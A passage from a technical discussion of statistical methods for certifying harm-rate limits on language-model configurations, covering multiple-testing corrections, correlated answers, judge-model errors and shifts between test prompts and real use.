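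$$r=\frac{0.011-0.010}{\sqrt{0.010\times0.990/20{,}000}}\approx1.4.$$

At an error rate of 5%, the critical value for a single configuration is 1.64. Splitting that error rate equally among 24 configurations raises the critical value for each to 2.87.

| True harm rate | True ratio | Chance of passing alone | Chance of passing as one of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.4 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.9% | 3.0 | 91% | 55% |
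| 0.8% | 4.8 | 99.9% | 97% |

The configuration at 1.0% needs about 61,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing if it is tested alone, and about 136,000 if it is one of 24 tested. A company could write or collect that many prompts, but it would then have to judge 3.3 million answers across all 24 configurations. A configuration at 0.8% passes easily with 20,000 prompts, even with the full correction.

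### Repeated answers and shared prompts

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that this causes from the noise that comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. If $q(X)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt $X$, and the company collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, then

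$$SE^2=\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}\big(q(X)\big)+\frac{E\big[q(X)(1-q(X))\big]}{K}\right).$$

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. Suppose 2% of prompts lead to a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. The harm rate is then 1.0%, and the two terms are about equal with one answer per prompt ($K=1$). Increasing this to ten answers raises the configuration's chance of passing alone from 41% to 61%, but raising it above 65% requires new prompts, however many answers are collected for each existing one.

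Ten answers to one prompt also contain much less information than answers to ten prompts. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the variance by

$$1+\rho(K-1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.5, so ten answers per prompt multiply the variance by 5.5. An analyst who treated all 200,000 answers as independent would report a standard error less than half the true one, and a configuration exactly on the limit would pass 24% of the time instead of 5%. The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt first, then compute the standard error across prompts.

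The same problem arises when prompts are related, such as 20 rewordings of one trick for getting around a model's refusals. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents a formula from Miller (2024) that adds the covariance between related prompts to the variance. If the 20,000 prompts consisted of 1,000 such groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 4,200 independent prompts. The configuration's chance of passing alone would fall from 41% to 16%.

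These mistakes seem to be common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that much too small, a configuration exactly on the limit would pass a 5% test 16% to 26% of the time.

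When the limit is relative to the baseline, using the same prompts for both configurations helps because the analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose both have a harm rate of 1.0% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points. With a separate set of 20,000 prompts for each, the new configuration would pass 26% of the time. If both instead answer the same 20,000 prompts, and give harmful answers to the same 0.8% of them, the chance of passing rises to 72%. As with similar threshold rules, the cases that both handle alike cancel out, so only the 0.4% of prompts on which they differ add noise.

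Wang measured these effects on tests of ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with an accuracy of about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Across many such tests, randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. This may not be true of harmful answers, which are much rarer than wrong ones.

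### Certifying a floor for each of 24 configurations

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses a guardrail based on scores instead of a count of harmful answers. The 24 candidates are six small open models, each with two system prompts and two decoding settings. A jury of three other language models scores each answer from 0 to 100. The jury's score is the median of the three scores minus a fifth of their range, so disagreement lowers it.

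Averages can hide bad answers, so the evaluation includes the 10th percentile of each configuration's scores. The configuration with the highest average score, 82.4, ranked 18th on this measure, with a 10th percentile of only 49.6.

The method, StepCOPS, first uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, set at the 7.5th percentile of its scores. It then uses 2,500 fresh prompts for an exact binomial test of whether fewer than 10% of the configuration's answers score below that floor. Setting the floor at the 7.5th percentile instead of the 10th leaves some room for noise. StepCOPS uses Holm's procedure to decide which floors to certify at an overall error rate of 5%, then returns the configuration with the highest certified floor. It abstains if it certifies no floor or if the highest certified floor is below a minimum fixed in advance.

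In one worked example, a configuration had 209 answers below its proposed floor of 62.4, two more than the Bonferroni correction allows. Holm's procedure had already certified nine other floors, which raised the p-value threshold from 0.0021 to 0.0033, and this configuration passed with a p-value of 0.0029. Its floor was the highest certified, so using Holm's procedure instead of Bonferroni changed which configuration the method returned.

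The chosen configuration's floor was valid in 96.4% of 500 trials, against a target of at least 95%. The average certified floor was 62.4, 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni. The method abstained in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for Bonferroni. Holm's procedure never certifies anything when Bonferroni certifies nothing, so the fall in abstentions must come from trials in which Bonferroni certified only floors below the minimum.

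These results are hard to reconcile with the procedure as described. A proposed floor is invalid only if the 7.5th percentile of 4,000 scores lands above the true 10th percentile. With independent prompts, this should happen less than once in ten million draws, so practically every floor should have been valid. Each floor should also pass the Bonferroni test about 88% of the time, which would certify about 21 of the 24. Shihab and colleagues instead report an average of 7.4, and 10.8 with Holm. Dependence between prompts could push both figures in the reported direction, but it would also break the assumption behind the guarantee. The proof of the guarantee does not rely on these trials, but the size of the advantage over Bonferroni does. If most floors already pass the Bonferroni test, Holm's procedure can add little.

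The certificate covers the lower tail of one jury's scores on a fixed mixture of 11 public benchmarks. Shihab and colleagues state that it does not cover human preferences or harm to people. It also lets up to 10% of answers score arbitrarily badly, so it could not enforce a harm limit of 1.1% even with a perfect jury. Certifying the first percentile the same way would take about eleven times as many prompts.

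### Testing a single trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a safety test of the kind Thomas and colleagues developed. They train a reward model to predict which answers people find more helpful, and a cost model to predict which they find more harmful. The guardrail is the average cost of the language model's answers, which must not exceed a threshold.

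Like HCPI, HC-RLHF builds one candidate on part of the data and tests it once on the rest, at the full error rate. It trains the candidate for high reward under a stricter constraint than the real one, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. The multiple depends partly on the size of the safety test, so the candidate has some slack in that test. The safety test is a t-test on the average cost, and HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

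In the main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a small model with 1,000 prompts and a permitted error rate of 10%. It never returned an unsafe model. With zero failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the result only just supports the 10% limit. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the training produced safe candidates but not that the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

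They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost during training but has no final test. At the two strictest of five thresholds, Safe RLHF produced an unsafe model, while HC-RLHF produced a safe one. Each comparison was a single trial. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it judged those from HC-RLHF less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

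The average cost can be low even when a few answers are harmful. If 99% of answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 100, the average is about −4, well below a threshold of zero. The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from comparisons between answers, so adding the same number to every cost would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. A certificate that the average cost is below zero therefore does not correspond to any fixed proportion of harmful answers.

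### When drawing more answers makes a model worse

Best-of-$N$ sampling improves a model's answers without retraining it. The model generates $N$ answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one that a separate scoring model scores highest. Increasing $N$ usually helps at first. But the scoring model makes mistakes, and a larger search is more likely to find bad answers that score well.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, treat each value of $N$ as a candidate policy and $N=1$ as the baseline. They assume that the company has records of single answers, with a measure of how good each one really was. To estimate what a larger $N$ would achieve, they weight each recorded answer by how much more likely best-of-$N$ would be to return it. If an answer scores higher than a share $F$ of the model's answers to the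 same prompt, and ties are negligible, this weight is

$$N F^{\,N-1}.$$

The weight depends only on the answer's rank, which the company can estimate by drawing more answers, so it does not need the probability of each text. But when $N$ is large, the estimate depends on very few records. At $N=256$, only answers in the top 2% or so get a weight above one, and the 3,973 recorded prompts in the main experiment had an effective sample size of about 25.

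The no-harm rule computes lower bounds on the improvement over $N=1$ that hold jointly for all candidate values of $N$, much like the sup-t bound. It picks the $N$ with the highest bound if that bound is above zero and otherwise uses $N=1$. The guarantee holds only in large samples.

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, so "harm" here means lower accuracy than with one sample, not harmful content. The table shows results for one model with two scoring models. With the first, keeping $N=1$ was best, while with the second, a larger $N$ could raise accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points.

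| Rule | Estimator | Harmful choices with the first scoring model | Average gain with the second, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | Doubly robust | 73% | 2.9 |
| Highest estimate | Inverse-propensity | 77% | 2.6 |
| No-harm rule | Doubly robust | 14% | 2.2 |
| No-harm rule | Inverse-propensity | 1% | 0.4 |

The no-harm rule greatly reduced harmful choices, but their rate was still 14%, well above the 5% that the bounds were supposed to allow. Schweisthal and colleagues attribute this to doubly robust intervals that are too narrow at large $N$. At $N=256$, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 85% of the time in this case. Extending the list to $N=512$ raised the rate of harmful choices to 33%. At the 14% rate, the average loss was small, about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

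The inverse-propensity version stayed within 5%, but its bounds were so wide that it missed most of the available gain. A company could avoid much of this trade-off by excluding values of $N$ with too few effective observations. It can count the effective observations before looking at answer quality, since the weights depend only on scores.

### Errors of the automatic judge

With hundreds of thousands of answers to check, a company usually relies on another language model to decide which are harmful. Suppose this judge misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. A configuration with a true harm rate of 1.3%, above the limit of 1.1%, then appears to have a rate of 1.04%. If it is tested alone at an error rate of 5%, the chance of falsely certifying it rises from 21% with 20,000 prompts to 84% with 200,000.

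Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have also labelled. Let $t$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and $\ell$ the limit on the harm rate. A configuration exactly on the limit gets flagged at the rate

$$a=f+(t-f)\,\ell,$$

so the test compares the observed rate of flags with $a$ instead of $\ell$. But the company knows $t$ and $f$ only from the human labels, and the standard error has to include that uncertainty:

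$$SE^2=\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{\ell^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\ell)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the human-labelled set. Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more answers.

For rare harms, the last term dominates. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and people have labelled 2,000 answers. By this formula, the configuration with a true harm rate of 1.0% passes about 10% of the time, whether the judge labels 20,000 answers or an unlimited number. It would pass 12% of the time using the 2,000 human labels alone, so the judge slightly lowers its chance of passing. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps, which in this example is a false-alarm rate below about 0.7%.

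They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe answers, and it did much better than using human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Their illustrative case used a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. They warn that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, as they are in the example here. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data and estimates the failure rate itself.

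A company can avoid relying on the judge for safety by using it only to choose a configuration. People then label a fresh random sample of that configuration's answers, and the company tests the configuration on those labels alone, at the full error rate. The judge's mistakes may lead to a worse choice, but they cannot cause a false certification. A configuration with a true harm rate of 0.5% would need about 1,500 human labels for an 80% chance of passing the 1.1% limit, while one at 1.0% would need about 61,000. It is therefore important to pick a configuration well below the limit. The certificate still depends on the accuracy of the labels, and people disagree about what is harmful.

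A cheaper check is to use judge models held out of the selection. Shihab and colleagues held out two, and the certified floors were valid by those judges' scores in 94.8% of trials, close to the 96.4% for the original jury. The jury agreed with the benchmarks' own labels 90% of the time on average, but disagreement on the other 10% of answers is a hundred times the gap of 0.1 percentage points in the harm-rate example.

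Shihab and colleagues also changed the style of answers while trying to preserve their meaning. Rewording refusals moved one judge's score by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases, and moved the jury's score by that much in 8.9%. All their checks were automatic, and they acknowledge that judges can agree because of shared training data or because they react to the same superficial features.

### From test prompts to real use

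A certificate for one set of prompts may not hold for another. Suppose 2% of test prompts are dangerous requests. The configuration gives a harmful answer to 20% of these and to 0.1% of the rest, so its overall harm rate is 0.5%. If dangerous requests make up 6% of real use, the rate rises to 1.3%, over the limit, although the model has not changed. A larger test set with the same mixture would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

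Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, but note that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Shihab and colleagues use a benchmark mixture that gives equal weight to safety, toxicity, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and factual accuracy, which is unlikely to match any company's traffic.

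One reply is to state the conditions under which the certificate still holds in deployment. In the example, the company could certify each kind of request separately. Suppose the joint upper bounds on the harm rate are 25% for dangerous requests and 0.15% for the rest. The overall rate then stays within 1.1% as long as dangerous requests make up less than 3.8% of real use, and the company can monitor that share after deployment. This accounts for a change in the mix of requests, but not for a new kind of dangerous request that causes harm more often than those in the test.

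Shihab and colleagues state a more general condition, that the lower tail of the scores must be no higher than the lower tail of real outcomes. They prove that test data alone cannot always show that this condition holds, using two situations that produce identical data but opposite outcomes. They also checked the condition on simulated robot-control tasks, where they could measure the real outcomes. It held for 76.4% of 140 policy-task combinations with their usual score, and for 93.6% with a deliberately pessimistic one. They recommend that a company abstain if it has no evidence that the condition holds.
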